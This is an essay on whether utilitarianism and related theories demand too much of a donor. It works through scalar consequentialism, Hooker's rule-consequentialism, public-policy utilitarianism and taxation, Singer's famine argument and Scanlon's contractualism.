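Norcross replies that reasons can guide people without being commands. If you judge that cauliflower is better for you than pizza, that will affect your choice, and more so if you think cauliflower is *much* better. Slote observed that a ranking gives plenty of guidance to a person who always prefers the morally better option. The only person left without guidance is someone who wants to do the least that morality requires, and Slote suspected that the problem is with that person.

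Achilles needs no more guidance than this, because typing the full number requires no sacrifice. The donor's case is harder because she has to weigh other people's needs against her own plans. Norcross says that a moral theory can't determine how much weight each of us gives moral reasons compared with prudential or aesthetic ones. So he can tell her that giving $20,000 is better than giving $6,000, and by how much, but not whether that is a good enough reason to give the extra $14,000. This gap is also the only place in his theory where she might find permission to keep the money.

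Norcross still lets people use the word "right". In *Morality by degrees* (2020), he allows that simple commands may be more useful in daily life than talk of stronger and weaker reasons. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, defines a right act as one at least as good as "the appropriate alternative", which depends on the conversation. The donor can truly say that giving 2% of her income is right when she is among colleagues who give 1%, but the same sentence may be false among people who have pledged half of theirs. Chappell objects that a line drawn this way has no moral significance, so it would be a mistake to care about it.

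### Case's argument

A theory that requires nothing can't require too much, and Norcross presents this as an advantage of his view. Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, thinks the advantage disappears once we ask what makes a theory demanding. A theory might be demanding because what it requires is burdensome, or because, if it is true, we have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. Case prefers the second account and supports it with the example of an onerous law that nobody enforces and everybody considers useless. The law requires a great deal but gives people no reason to comply, and nobody worries about a morality that is demanding only in that way.

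He then starts from something Norcross says in defence of his own view. Critics complain that a theory without requirements can't even forbid murder. Norcross answers that the badness of an outcome gives us as much reason to avoid it as its wrongness would. Case argues from there:

1. Scalar consequentialism gives us as much reason to avoid murdering for profit as maximising consequentialism does.
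2. Maximising consequentialism gives us a decisive reason to avoid it.
3. So scalar consequentialism gives us a decisive reason too.
4. Scalar consequentialism gives us the same reason to donate all our disposable income to famine relief as to avoid murdering for profit.
5. So scalar consequentialism gives us a decisive reason to donate all our disposable income.

A consequentialist will find the fourth step hard to deny, outrageous as it sounds. If $5,000 saves a life, killing someone for $5,000 has much the same result as keeping $5,000 that would have saved someone. In both cases, one more person is dead and one person is $5,000 better off. Murder also spreads fear, so the reason not to kill is somewhat stronger than the reason to donate. But the argument requires only that the reason to donate be decisive, and that reason is very strong if the donor can save several people a year.

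A scalar utilitarian could resist the second step by saying that moral reasons aren't always decisive. The donor would then have most moral reason to give $35,000, but perhaps most reason overall to keep some of it. Norcross's remark about prudential and aesthetic reasons leaves room for this. Case points out that a maximiser can say the same thing: morality requires the $35,000, but the donor doesn't always have most reason to do what morality requires. Both replies rely on the claim that morality can be outweighed, and removing the word "duty" adds nothing to that claim. The claim also has a drawback, since it would allow the reason not to murder for profit to be outweighed too.

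Case extends the argument to satisficing. Suppose Sally can buy Susan either of two presents at the same price, and buying either is more than her duty. One present would give Susan 25 more units of pleasure than the other. The satisficer and the scalar utilitarian agree that it is better, and by how much. They disagree only about options that fall short of duty, which the satisficer calls wrong and the scalar utilitarian calls very bad, and Norcross has said that this difference does not affect our reasons. So a satisficer can tell the donor that $6,000 is enough, but she still has most reason to give $35,000 unless he also holds that her own interests outweigh the recipients' needs beyond $6,000.

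An obvious reply is that obligations differ from mere reasons because people who break them deserve guilt and resentment. Case imagines two theories that agree about how much reason Sam has to do something and how useful it would be to blame him if he doesn't. Only one adds that the blame would be fitting. If Sam has a reason to avoid deserving blame, that theory gives him an extra reason to act, so the two don't agree about his reasons after all. If he has no such reason, Case finds it hard to see why the theory that calls blame fitting is more demanding.

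This seems too quick. If Sam deserves blame, other people are entitled to complain and expect an answer from him, whether or not this gives him any further reason to act. According to White, the demandingness objection arises because people resent having to answer for everyone they could have helped, and a theory without obligations might well relieve them of that. Case's argument works much better against people whose complaint is about money.

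Tobia doesn't discuss Case, but he shows how a scalar utilitarian might accept that the scalar view makes demands and still prefer it. These demands compare the available options. If a donor can give $35,000, $6,000 or nothing, she should give something rather than nothing, and $35,000 rather than $6,000. A donor who gives $6,000 meets the first demand and fails the second, so she deserves some praise and some blame. A maximiser makes only one demand, which she fails.

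Giving partial credit is sensible, but Tobia's way of counting doesn't quite achieve it. A donor who gives nothing fails the first demand and trivially meets the second, because she doesn't give $6,000. She therefore fails one demand out of two, just like the donor who gave $6,000. To tell the two apart, Tobia would have to weight each demand by how much good the person failed to do. He also accepts that someone who met every demand would act exactly as a maximiser would, and he doubts that fully complying with morality should be easy. He judges the donor's gift more fairly, but she would still have to give $35,000 to meet every demand.

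### An ideal and a minimum

Chappell thinks that maximisers, satisficers and scalar utilitarians can all be right, because "ought" has more than one meaning. It can refer to what you have most reason to do. In that sense the donor ought to do the best she can, and the word describes an ideal. It can also refer to the minimum that decency requires, and anyone who falls below that deserves blame. Between the minimum and the ideal, actions are only better or worse, and there is no further standard for how high she should aim.

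People seem to use both meanings. We hold others to account when they fall below minimal decency, but we rarely ask how much they gave to charity last year. Chappell also thinks imperfect people need a standard to fall back on. Someone who knows she will never do the best she can might otherwise conclude that it doesn't matter how badly she does.

Chappell would find the donor's minimum by asking how much effort a person with adequate concern for others would be willing to make in her position, and then requiring the best results she can get with that much effort. Utilitarianism doesn't specify how much concern is adequate, so the figure has to come from a separate theory of blame. It could be $6,000 or a good deal more, since a person who knows that a few thousand dollars will save a life, and could easily spare the money, may not seem adequately concerned if she gives only a little.

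If the figure is $6,000, the donor is better off than she would be with the excuse of blameless wrongdoing, because keeping the rest is not wrong. The change is also more than verbal, since nobody can fairly call her a wrongdoer and nobody is entitled to demand the other $29,000. If her objection was to guilt and censure, Chappell has answered it.

If the donor objected to the sacrifice, he hasn't answered her objection. He urges consequentialists to hold that the best act is what we have most reason to do overall, not just morally, and he says that falling short of it is then a kind of mistake, even when nobody is to blame. A donor who accepts this and acts on her strongest reasons will give $35,000, just as she would if it were her duty. To keep the money without making a mistake, she needs to believe that her own life gives her reasons that can outweigh a greater benefit to a stranger.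 That may well be true, but then giving everyone's interests equal weight doesn't settle what she should do, and a maximising utilitarian could say the same without giving up the word "duty".

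## Utilitarianism for rules and public institutions

A utilitarian can also apply the standard only to rules, laws and policies, and not to individual acts such as the donor's monthly gift. Whether the donor may keep her money then depends on what the best rules require of people like her, and she might satisfy them without doing the most good she can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* traces the idea to George Berkeley, an Irish philosopher who wrote in 1712 that people should frame moral rules for the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". Some of his successors apply this approach to all of morality, while others apply utilitarianism only to government.

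### Hooker's ideal code

In Hooker's rule-consequentialism, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere in each new generation internalised it. His full formula, which Woollard (2022) quotes in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, also gives some priority to the well-being of the worst off, so it is not strictly utilitarian.

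Someone who has internalised a rule against lying is disposed to tell the truth, feels guilty when she lies and disapproves when other people do. Getting people to internalise a rule takes time and effort, which Hooker counts against the rule. It takes more if the code is long or complicated, or if it goes against people's natural inclinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with two codes. Code A is simple and undemanding. Code B is more demanding and would do 5 units more good once people accepted it, but 7 units must be subtracted for teaching B and only 1 for teaching A, which leaves A one unit ahead.

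Hooker considers the burden of teaching a moral code to children who don't yet have one. If he counted the burden of changing adults' minds, people's attachment to sexist rules would give a sexist society a reason to keep them. He also assumes that about 90% of people accept the code, since a code designed for universal acceptance would not need rules about punishment.

Rules can also affect people in ways that don't depend on obedience. A rule against taking a special interest in one's own children would distress many parents even before they had to act on it, and some could follow it only by suppressing their affection. Children also need someone who knows them well to take responsibility for them over many years. So Hooker's code requires people to look after their children and friends. It also forbids assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking, and requires people to do some good for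 others in general. A further rule requires people to prevent disasters, and it can override the others.

In the earlier example of a thousand donors, a stricter morality failed because few people complied with it. Hooker assumes that nearly everyone accepts the code he is testing, so a strict code fails only if getting people to accept it is too burdensome.

Critics used to argue that any such code would collapse into act-utilitarianism. The best code would seem to need an exception whenever breaking a rule would do more good, and with enough exceptions it would require exactly the acts that do the most good. Hooker's way of choosing rules blocks this argument, because nobody could teach children a code with endless exceptions, and people would stop trusting each other if they knew that everyone was ready to add another.

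### Recommended and wrong

Most act-utilitarians agree with Hooker that people should usually decide by rules like these. They disagree with him about whether the rules help make acts right or wrong, and he thinks their position is hard to live with.

Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, but nobody saw you, and you can tell that the truth will annoy her and create tension. No disaster will follow either way. The decision procedure that act-utilitarians recommend includes a rule against lying, so you tell the truth. But if a lie would have had slightly better expected consequences, their criterion implies that you acted wrongly, even though you followed the procedure they recommend.

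Blame makes this worse because act-utilitarians usually judge it by its effects. They could in principle recommend blaming you for an act that was right by their criterion and that you chose by their procedure. Hooker admits that this is not a contradiction, but he finds it extremely counterintuitive. Act-utilitarians could instead blame people only for doing wrong without an excuse. That would tie blame to wrongness again, but the honest employee would still have done wrong by following their advice.

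Hooker avoids the conflict by making the rules part of the criterion. You were right to tell the truth because the best code requires honesty. Similarly, if the best code requires $12,000 a year from someone with the donor's income, the donor does nothing wrong by giving that much and keeping the rest.

An act-utilitarian could reply that a good method can naturally have a bad result. A saver who buys an index fund has chosen sensibly even if some other share does better. But nobody would say the saver acted *wrongly*, and Hooker's complaint depends on calling the act wrong. The complaint has little force against a scalar utilitarian, who says only that the lie would have been slightly better, but much more against someone who tells the donor that she may follow a moderate rule and that she does wrong each time she follows it.

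Critics have long called Hooker's own theory incoherent. If he chooses rules for the good they do, it seems odd to keep one when breaking it would do more good. He answers that he argues for the theory on the grounds that it fits our considered moral convictions better than any other impartial principle does, and that this argument doesn't start from a commitment to doing the most good. He also cites Susan Wolf, who points out that someone can think the purpose of morality as a social practice is the greatest good without making that the purpose of her own life. In *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (2026), he considers several other arguments, including one from contractualism, which bases morality on rules people could agree to.

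The answer is coherent, but it limits how much reassurance the donor can take from the theory. If her conviction that morality can't require $35,000 a year is part of the evidence for Hooker's theory, the theory can't independently support that conviction. The German surveys also found that many people don't share it.

### Starvation as a disaster

The rule about preventing disasters could bring back all the demands the rest of the code was supposed to avoid. Hooker himself points out that innocent people starving is a disaster, and that you can often save some of them by giving to the best charities. Since there are always more people to save, without a limit the rule would require you to keep giving until you were poor yourself.

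Hooker therefore limits the rule. People must help those in greater need even if their sacrifices add up to a significant loss over a lifetime, but they need not sacrifice more than that. When the donor decides whether to give again, she may count what she has already given. At $6,000 a year, she would give $240,000 over a forty-year career, and at some point she may say that she has done enough. Hooker makes an exception to this limit for extraordinary cases, such as saving a significant proportion of humanity.

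He doesn't put a figure on "significant", and says that the standard has to be vague to be flexible. A tenth of the donor's income over her whole career would be a significant sacrifice, but so would a third of it, and the difference is about $14,000 a year.

A lifetime limit could also permit someone to let a child drown. In an example Woollard takes from Robert Noggle, Alice has already given as much as the limit requires when she comes across a child drowning in a shallow pond. Saving the child would only muddy her clothes, but if she has no further duty to make sacrifices for others, she may walk past and still think of herself as generous.

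Woollard offers an alternative to removing the limit, based on Peter Unger's story about Bob. Bob is about to retire and has put nearly all his savings into a Bugatti that he can't insure. A runaway trolley is heading for a trapped child, and Bob can save the child only by diverting the trolley into his car. Most people think he must do so, although few think that everyone must give their life savings to famine relief. Woollard concludes that what counts as a disaster should depend on the kind of sacrifice involved and on the person's relation to the victim. Hooker already accepts something similar for other rules, since he thinks it takes a larger disaster to justify seriously injuring someone than to justify breaking a promise.

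In her own view, people have a duty to contribute regularly to meet continuing needs, and a separate duty to make large sacrifices when they are personally involved in a crisis. A person is more likely to be involved if she is nearby, has met the victim or is the only one who can help. Alice must therefore wade into the pond however much she has given to charity, while the donor must give regularly but need not give up her savings.

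This fits ordinary judgements better, but it still limits how much people must sacrifice. Woollard accepts that someone who keeps running into emergencies may eventually say she has sacrificed enough. She also says that nearness and personal contact matter morally only because there must be some way to pick out the few cases in which a lot can be required of people, and people naturally respond to these features. A recipient living on $1,000 a year might accept that as an account of how donors think and still ask why it should count against him.

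### How much people can learn to give

The limit depends on Hooker's claim that a more demanding code would take too much effort to teach. Sauchelli (2025) doubts this in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*. Novice Buddhists learn that no enduring self exists, which may encourage them to be more impartial. People have also learned to accept human sacrifice and suicide attacks, and it isn't clear that this teaching took much effort beyond starting early. If children can learn these things, they could perhaps also learn to give away a large part of their income.

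These examples don't show that 90% of people could learn such a thing, and suicide attackers are a tiny minority even where others admire them. But the benefits would be enormous. At GiveWell's average cost per life saved, a person who gives $20,000 a year for forty years saves about 145 to 230 people. It is hard to believe that the burden of teaching one child to give this much would outweigh the value of those lives. The philosophers Tom Carson and Tim Mulgan have argued that rule-consequentialism is extremely demanding in the real world.

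Hooker has a better reply than the difficulty of teaching a demanding code, because he assumes that nearly everyone accepts the code. If nearly all affluent people gave even a tenth of their income, the cheapest ways of saving lives would soon be fully funded, and further gifts would achieve much less. The assumption that other people will help therefore does a good deal to keep each donor's duty moderate, but most other people don't actually help.

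Sauchelli also thinks that the difficulty of teaching people a more demanding morality is the wrong kind of reason for limiting what morality demands. Suppose you may spend fifteen minutes counting blades of grass instead of helping your local community. On this theory, you may do so because it would be too hard to teach people otherwise, which doesn't seem to be what makes it permissible. He considers counting only difficulties that arise from human nature, such as people's attachment to their families. But some people are naturally violent, and nobody thinks morality should demand less of them because of it. Deciding which natural tendencies morality should accommodate therefore requires some basis other than how hard they are to overcome.

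### A philosophy for officials

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Robert Goodin (1995) more directly limits utilitarianism to public life, arguing that the features that may disqualify it as a personal morality make it a good guide for public officials. Although people don't want their friends to calculate, they want an official to do so when she awards a contract or decides where to build a hospital, and they would object if she favoured people she knew.

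Officials also have to make decisions for large numbers of people they will never meet. According to an Independent Institute review of the book, Goodin thinks it appropriate for them to deal in aggregates and averages, but thinks they too should work through rules and principles rather than do whatever they think will maximise utility in each case. He adopts the label "Government House utilitarianism", but uses it to mean utilitarianism for people in public office, not the secrecy that Sidgwick was willing to allow.

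Woodard (2019), in *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously*, observes that governments have long used cost–benefit analysis, a broadly utilitarian method, and that many have more recently adopted the explicit aim of promoting national well-being. Yet many philosophers think well-known objections have refuted utilitarianism. Goodin's distinction would explain how both the governments' practice and the philosophers' view could be reasonable, since some of the best-known objections concern what utilitarianism requires of private individuals.

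Bailey (1997), in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, gives another reason to start with institutions. The results of what one person does often depend on what many others do, so she may not be able to work out her own part from a general duty to make things go as well as possible. Institutions can give her specific responsibilities, and people can use the principle of utility to help decide which institutions to have. This explains well why a clerk should process the forms on her desk without asking whether some other activity would do more good. It fits the donor less well, because she can buy malaria nets with a fair idea of what they will achieve without knowing what anyone else is doing.

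Goodin's view is attractive to anyone worried about demandingness because an official who moves a million dollars from one programme to another gives up none of her own money, though someone still has to supply the million dollars.

### Quiggin and Chappell on Sidgwick

In January 2026, Quiggin blamed Sidgwick for turning utilitarianism from a public philosophy into an ethic for individuals. He dated the change to 1874, the year after Mill's death, when Sidgwick published *The Methods of Ethics*. The book defined utilitarianism as a theory about which conduct is objectively right, and Quiggin thinks the theory has been "impossibly demanding" ever since.

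Chappell replied that Mill had already applied the theory to individuals. Mill wrote that "actions", not just policies, are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness. Chappell is right about the history, because eighty years before Sidgwick's book came out, Godwin was discussing whether to leave one's mother in a burning building.

Chappell also denied that the demands are a problem. He reads Sidgwick's "ought" as describing an ideal, and we shouldn't be surprised if an ideal is impossibly demanding. As before, this reading may relieve the donor of guilt, but it doesn't give her a reason to keep the money.

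Chappell agrees with Quiggin that utilitarianism is especially convincing as a guide to public policy, but he doesn't see how it follows that individuals shouldn't try to do more good. Quiggin therefore needs to explain why the utilitarian standard applies to a finance minister at work but not when she spends her salary.

The philosopher Chris Bertram raised a similar difficulty about national borders. A law passed in the United States affects people elsewhere, and Bertram thought it obvious that anyone evaluating the law must count those effects. He also objected that you can't rescue a theory by restricting its scope whenever it leads to an absurd conclusion. Quiggin answered that Sidgwick had discussed taxation in entirely national terms, and that attempts to build ethics on unrestricted axioms lead to impossibility results, much as they have in voting theory. Even if Quiggin is right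 that some restriction is necessary, he still has to show that it should follow national borders. This restriction matters a great deal to the donor, because the people she could help most live in other countries.

Quiggin came closer to giving a reason in November 2026, when he tried to derive his division of labour between individuals, governments and judges from an ethic of care. He drew on Nel Noddings's *Caring*, which is about the relation between a carer and the person cared for. He suggests that we start by caring for the people around us and should extend that care to their neighbours and so on, ideally to all of humanity. In his view, we have to judge what is good for people close to us, but we don't know strangers well enough to do that, so we should leave such judgements to them and treat them impartially. He thinks this takes us most of the way to a consequentialist politics,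 but concedes that he hasn't worked out the derivation in any detail.

The proposal explains well why a mother shouldn't treat her son as one of eight billion people. It is less clear why care for distant strangers should affect how she votes but not what she does with her money. His complaint about sacrificing family and friends for a marginally greater benefit doesn't apply to the donor's first $1,000. She could give that much without neglecting anyone, and it would do a recipient about 41 times as much good as it would do her.

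### The donor's gift as a tax

Suppose the donor lets a utilitarian government decide what she gives. There are ten million taxpayers like her, each with $60,000 a year after existing taxes, and twenty million people living on $1,000 a year. The government can impose a new tax and divide the proceeds equally among those twenty million.

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that utilitarians have to balance two considerations here. Money usually does more good for people who have less of it, which favours equal shares, but people also produce more when they can keep what they earn, which favours some inequality. If taxes had no effect on work, and well-being again rose with the logarithm of consumption, the best tax would take $39,333 from every taxpayer and leave all thirty million people with $20,667 each. The table uses invented figures to show a more realistic case, in which people earn less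 as the tax rises.

| New tax | She earns | She pays | She keeps | Each recipient lives on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $59,000 | $5,900 | $53,100 | $3,950 |
| 20% | $57,000 | $11,400 | $45,600 | $6,700 |
| 40% | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $11,000 |
| 60% | $30,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 |

Of these options, the 40% tax does the most good, if we ignore the free time that people gain by working less. It costs the donor $20,000 a year, the most she could keep giving voluntarily. It leaves her with only $30,000, and she can't stop paying when she gets tired of it.

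So applying utilitarianism to policy instead of personal choices doesn't by itself reduce the sacrifice. A government that cared only about its own citizens might ask for much less, but only because it ignored foreigners. Quiggin can't easily accept that, since he wants care to extend to all of humanity.

The tax does change other things that people dislike about utilitarianism. The donor doesn't have to choose between a dinner and a stranger's medicine, because the government has already taken the money for the medicine. If the tax is all she owes, she can spend the remaining $30,000 without justifying each purchase, which should ease White's worry about having to answer for other people's misery. Her colleagues pay too, so she doesn't have to live more cheaply than everyone she knows. She may well find a $20,000 tax easier to bear than a gift of the same size.

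### Other people's sacrifices

If the donor votes for the tax, she is also voting to take $20,000 from each of ten million other people, some of whom will strongly object. Asking her to do this is a different kind of demand from asking her to give her own money. Dan Moller observes in *Governing Least*, in a passage reproduced by Econlib, that utilitarians often urge people to sacrifice their own interests but seldom urge them to sacrifice other people's, although their theory supports both. He thinks imposing sacrifices is the harder part of living as a utilitarian.

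In one of Moller's two examples, your grandmother keeps tens of thousands of dollars under her mattress. You could give her a fatal nudge, take the money and save many lives, and nobody would ever know. In the other, you help your son, a doctor, with his paperwork, and you could secretly divert $1,000 of his money to a charity that would do more good with it. Most people give less than they think they should, but Moller argues that they don't even regard stealing from their children for charity as an ideal they fall short of.

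He has already set aside theories that follow good rules, so the examples don't count directly against Hooker, whose code forbids theft and murder. They do raise the question of why a utilitarian who wouldn't take $1,000 from her son may vote for a tax that takes $20,000 from him. One answer is that the tax is general and public, so she pays it too, and he can plan for it and campaign to repeal it. If parents could take money from their children's bank accounts whenever they saw a better use for it, family members would soon stop trusting each other.

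John Halstead, commenting on the passage, objected that almost everyone accepts some imposed sacrifice. The British courts foreseeably punish some innocent people every year, and the public accepts this to have a criminal justice system. Another commenter replied that the courts don't punish innocent people *deliberately*. But taxes take money from people deliberately, and few of Moller's readers would abolish taxation.

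This weakens Moller's claim that utilitarians keep quiet about other people's sacrifices, because those who work on public policy recommend such sacrifices all the time. But his point is still a problem for anyone who tries to make utilitarianism less demanding by applying it to politics, because a taxpayer who finds the argument unconvincing still has to pay, whereas a donor can refuse to give.

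### When the government does too little

Suppose the legislature won't consider a 40% tax and passes a 1% tax instead. The donor pays $600, and each recipient's income rises to $1,300. If utilitarianism applies only to governments, she has done her part and may keep the other $59,400.

In *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility*, Goodin argues that individuals, as citizens and voters, share officials' duty to act as utilitarians in public affairs. On this view, a voter must support the policy that does the most good, even if it raises her own taxes.

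Voting may achieve a lot for the little time it takes. Suppose a close election will decide whether to raise the tax from $600 to $2,000, which would bring in another $14 billion a year. If she has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote, voting is worth an expected $1,400 to the recipients in the first year alone. In a one-sided election it is worth far less. Either way, it takes her about an hour, and she can still give on the same day. If she has a duty to help where she can, voting well meets only part of it. Paying her $600 in tax meets little more of it. The tax reduces the most she can give without losing her job from $35,000 to $34,400, and another $1,000 would still do a recipient about 34 times as much good as it would do her. Under the 40% tax, it would do the recipient only 2.6 times as much good as it would do her.

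Hooker's theory also applies to people whose neighbours ignore the best rules. David Lyons objected in 1965 that it is unfair to make someone keep a burdensome rule when others break it. Douglas Portmore later argued that she has no sufficient reason to keep it if doing so achieves nothing, as when one person cuts her pollution and nobody else does. Derek Parfit answered that the best code would contain a rule against making sacrifices that do no good. Such a rule would excuse her from cutting her pollution alone, but it wouldn't excuse a donor from buying malaria nets, because the nets protect people whether or not anyone else buys them.

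Other people's failures may even increase what she owes. According to Sauchelli, when more than about a tenth of people ignore Hooker's code, the rule about preventing disasters can require the others to do more than their normal part, up to the lifetime limit. So her duty may not be moderate, even though it would be in a world where nearly everyone gave. Liam Murphy would let her stop at the share she would owe in that world, but this requires a principle of fairness among donors, which doesn't follow from adding up well-being.

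## Equal moral claims as a source of demands

Many people who have never been utilitarians care about fairness among donors and believe that a stranger's claim to help is as good as a neighbour's. Someone can hold that belief about strangers while refusing to make utilitarian calculations and denying that total well-being determines what is right. She then rejects utilitarianism both as a decision procedure and as a framework, but several philosophers think she still owes almost as much as utilitarianism would require.

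### Singer and the refugees

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the whole world had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, more than most countries, but its share of the cost of developing Concorde had already passed £275 million. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, used the emergency to argue that people in rich countries are badly wrong about what they owe:

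1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to relief organisations, affluent people can prevent such suffering and death without a comparable sacrifice.
4. So they ought to give, and they do wrong if they don't.

Singer's argument depends mostly on the second premise, which he illustrates with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and save the child, because muddy clothes hardly matter and the child's death would be very bad.

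Singer also offers a moderate version of that premise, which applies only to *very* bad things and excuses people from sacrificing anything morally significant. He believes the strong version, under which people must give until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. They would then live much like the refugees. Because he allows for practical limits, such as people wearing themselves out and then helping less, the strong version would require the donor to give about $35,000 a year, the same amount as under maximising utilitarianism. The moderate version might excuse her from much of that, since losing more than half her income is surely significant, but it would not excuse buying new clothes only to look well dressed. Singer expects that if everybody followed even the moderate version, the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear.

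None of Singer's premises refers to calculation or total happiness. He counts doing something wrong in itself as a sacrifice, so a reader who thinks theft is wrong whatever its results need not steal for famine relief. The principle also covers only the prevention of bad things, and Singer leaves open the possibility that making other people as happy as possible is good but not required. The principle does require comparing the donor's loss with the harm she could prevent, but not adding up everyone's happiness. The difference matters when the donor has little left. If she has $2,100 and a recipient would gain 7% more than she would lose by giving, a maximiser has to tell her to give, whereas Singer can say that her loss is comparable and that she may stop.

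In a later postscript, Singer says he wanted an argument that would appeal "not only to utilitarians", and therefore left readers to decide what is morally significant. The philosopher John Arthur pointed out that someone could think dressing fashionably is morally significant without being obviously irrational, and the moderate version would then require little of her. Singer conceded that this makes that version too weak, though he thought most people would admit to spending considerable sums on things that don't matter by their own standards.

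### The same conclusion without a theory

Peter Unger, who invented the story of Bob and his Bugatti, reached a similar conclusion in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). He held that an affluent person must give groups such as Oxfam and Unicef most of what she owns and most of what she will earn for the foreseeable future. He compared people's reactions to different cases and argued that this demanding view is already implicit in values they hold. He explicitly denied relying on a moral theory.

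In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, McMahan (2016) complains that philosophers who attack demanding views of charity mostly repeat what Bernard Williams said against utilitarianism in the 1970s. John Gray, for example, rejects the idea that people are responsible for evils they could have prevented, and concludes that if utilitarianism requires it, this counts against utilitarianism. McMahan replies that Singer and Unger never relied on utilitarianism, so critics must find a mistake in their arguments rather than just refute utilitarianism.

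McMahan is right about that, but Williams may still be useful to the critic. The critic could argue that a person's deepest commitments are of comparable moral importance to the harms she could prevent. This would challenge the application of Singer's principle, not any theory behind it. The critic could also agree that the passer-by must save the child but deny that the general principle explains why. Perhaps he must do it because he is there, or because such emergencies are rare. Singer's answer is that a child ten yards away and a Bengali ten thousand miles away have the same need, and that modern relief organisations can reach both. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks distance matters in itself, but it doesn't settle whether someone who must help in a rare emergency must also give money regularly.

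### What a contractualist owes

Contractualism seems to suit people who accept that everyone has equal moral claims but reject the utilitarian method of adding up benefits and harms across people. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle, you compare one person's objection to it with another person's objection to the alternative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, many people's small complaints don't combine to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

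Suppose a principle permits the donor to spend $5,000 on herself when the money would save a child's life. The child can object that she will die. If a stricter principle requires the donor to give the money, the donor can object only that she will be $5,000 poorer. The donor's objection is much weaker, so it is hard to see how she could reasonably reject the stricter principle. Scanlon used similar reasoning to arrive at what he calls the Rescue Principle, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when you could do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice.

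Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that the reasoning requires more than moderate sacrifices. Giving away most of your income and spending much of your spare time campaigning would be a great sacrifice, but still far less bad than an agonising death. So the person facing death could reject any principle that excused you from making that sacrifice. Ashford concludes that, in the world as it is, contractualist duties to people in need are not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones.

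She adds that utilitarianism would demand less in a better world, whereas contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any world we could realistically bring about. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, based partly on her paper, suggests why. Jeb is an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and lives under a flight path. He gains nothing from air travel, but it exposes him to a tiny risk of death from falling debris. A utilitarian can weigh that risk against the convenience of millions of passengers. A contractualist who considers each person's complaint separately may have to ban flying or explain why Jeb's complaint is unreasonable.

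Hills (2010), in *Utilitarianism, contractualism and demandingness*, answers that utilitarianism is still more demanding than contractualism because it implies extremely stringent duties to wild animals. That may be so, but the donor would owe most of her spare income to people under either theory.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now accepts that his way of testing principles tends towards maximal demands, although he thinks it can stop short of them. He also criticises philosophers for usually asking only whether a morality takes too much from people who are able to make sacrifices. He thinks they should also ask whether the people who would go without help have sufficient reason to accept what happens to them if nobody has to make those sacrifices.

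### From equal claims to equal weight

All these arguments start from something weaker than utilitarianism, and the disputed step comes when they move from strangers to the donor herself. Singer says that anyone who accepts impartiality or equality can't discriminate against a person merely because he is far away. This compares one stranger with another. It tells the donor not to prefer a needy person in her own town to a needier one abroad, but it doesn't yet tell her how to compare either of them with herself. For that, the argument needs a second premise:

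1. No person's claim to a decent life or to help is inferior to another's.
2. When a person decides what to do, she must give her own interests no more weight than anyone else's.
3. So the donor must count her own loss exactly as she would count a stranger's.

A person can consistently accept the first premise and reject the second. A parent does this if she feeds her own children first and thinks other parents may do the same.

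In his postscript, Singer defends the second premise against Arthur, who had argued that we may give greater weight to our own interests simply because they are ours. Singer replies that some element of impartiality or universalizability is part of the idea of a moral judgment. He accepts that life usually goes better when each person takes primary responsibility for herself, but he regards this as a useful arrangement that should be set aside when people are starving.

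Universalizability alone can't show that everyone's interests have equal weight. It requires the donor to apply the same principles to everyone in the same circumstances, and she does that if she says that everyone may favour their own interests to the same degree. Singer needs a stronger kind of impartiality that rules out favouring oneself even when everyone else may do likewise. But that is very close to the equal weight he was trying to establish.

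Rejecting the second premise does not free the donor from large demands. Singer's moderate version and Scanlon's Rescue Principle both let her care more about herself than about strangers, but they still require her to act whenever a small sacrifice would prevent something terrible, and small sacrifices add up. In *Give Till It Hurts?*, Noggle (2009) takes from James Fishkin a dilemma for anyone who wants a moderate position. If a principle is strong enough to make her save one life at a small sacrifice, it becomes overwhelming when applied to each of the millions of people she could save this way, but a principle weak enough to avoid this would let her leave the first person to die.

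### Permissions that the badly off could accept

Samuel Scheffler's multiplier, which lets people give their own interests extra weight, is the best-known attempt to include a permission to favour oneself in a moral theory. Besides Kagan's objection, it faces the problem of finding the right number. If well-being again rises with the logarithm of consumption, a multiplier of 42 lets the donor keep her whole $60,000, while one of 37.5 requires her to give $6,000.

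The figures become much more extreme when the money prevents serious illness. Noggle imagines that learning the guitar matters a quarter as much to him as his eyesight, and that the lessons cost $5,000. Early treatment for trachoma, a disease that causes blindness, costs less than $2 a patient, so the same money could treat 2,500 people. To justify taking the lessons, he would have to give his own interests ten thousand times the weight of a stranger's. That weighting would also let someone refuse to spend a dollar on water to put out a small fire that was about to destroy a stranger's $10,000 car, which few moderates want to permit.

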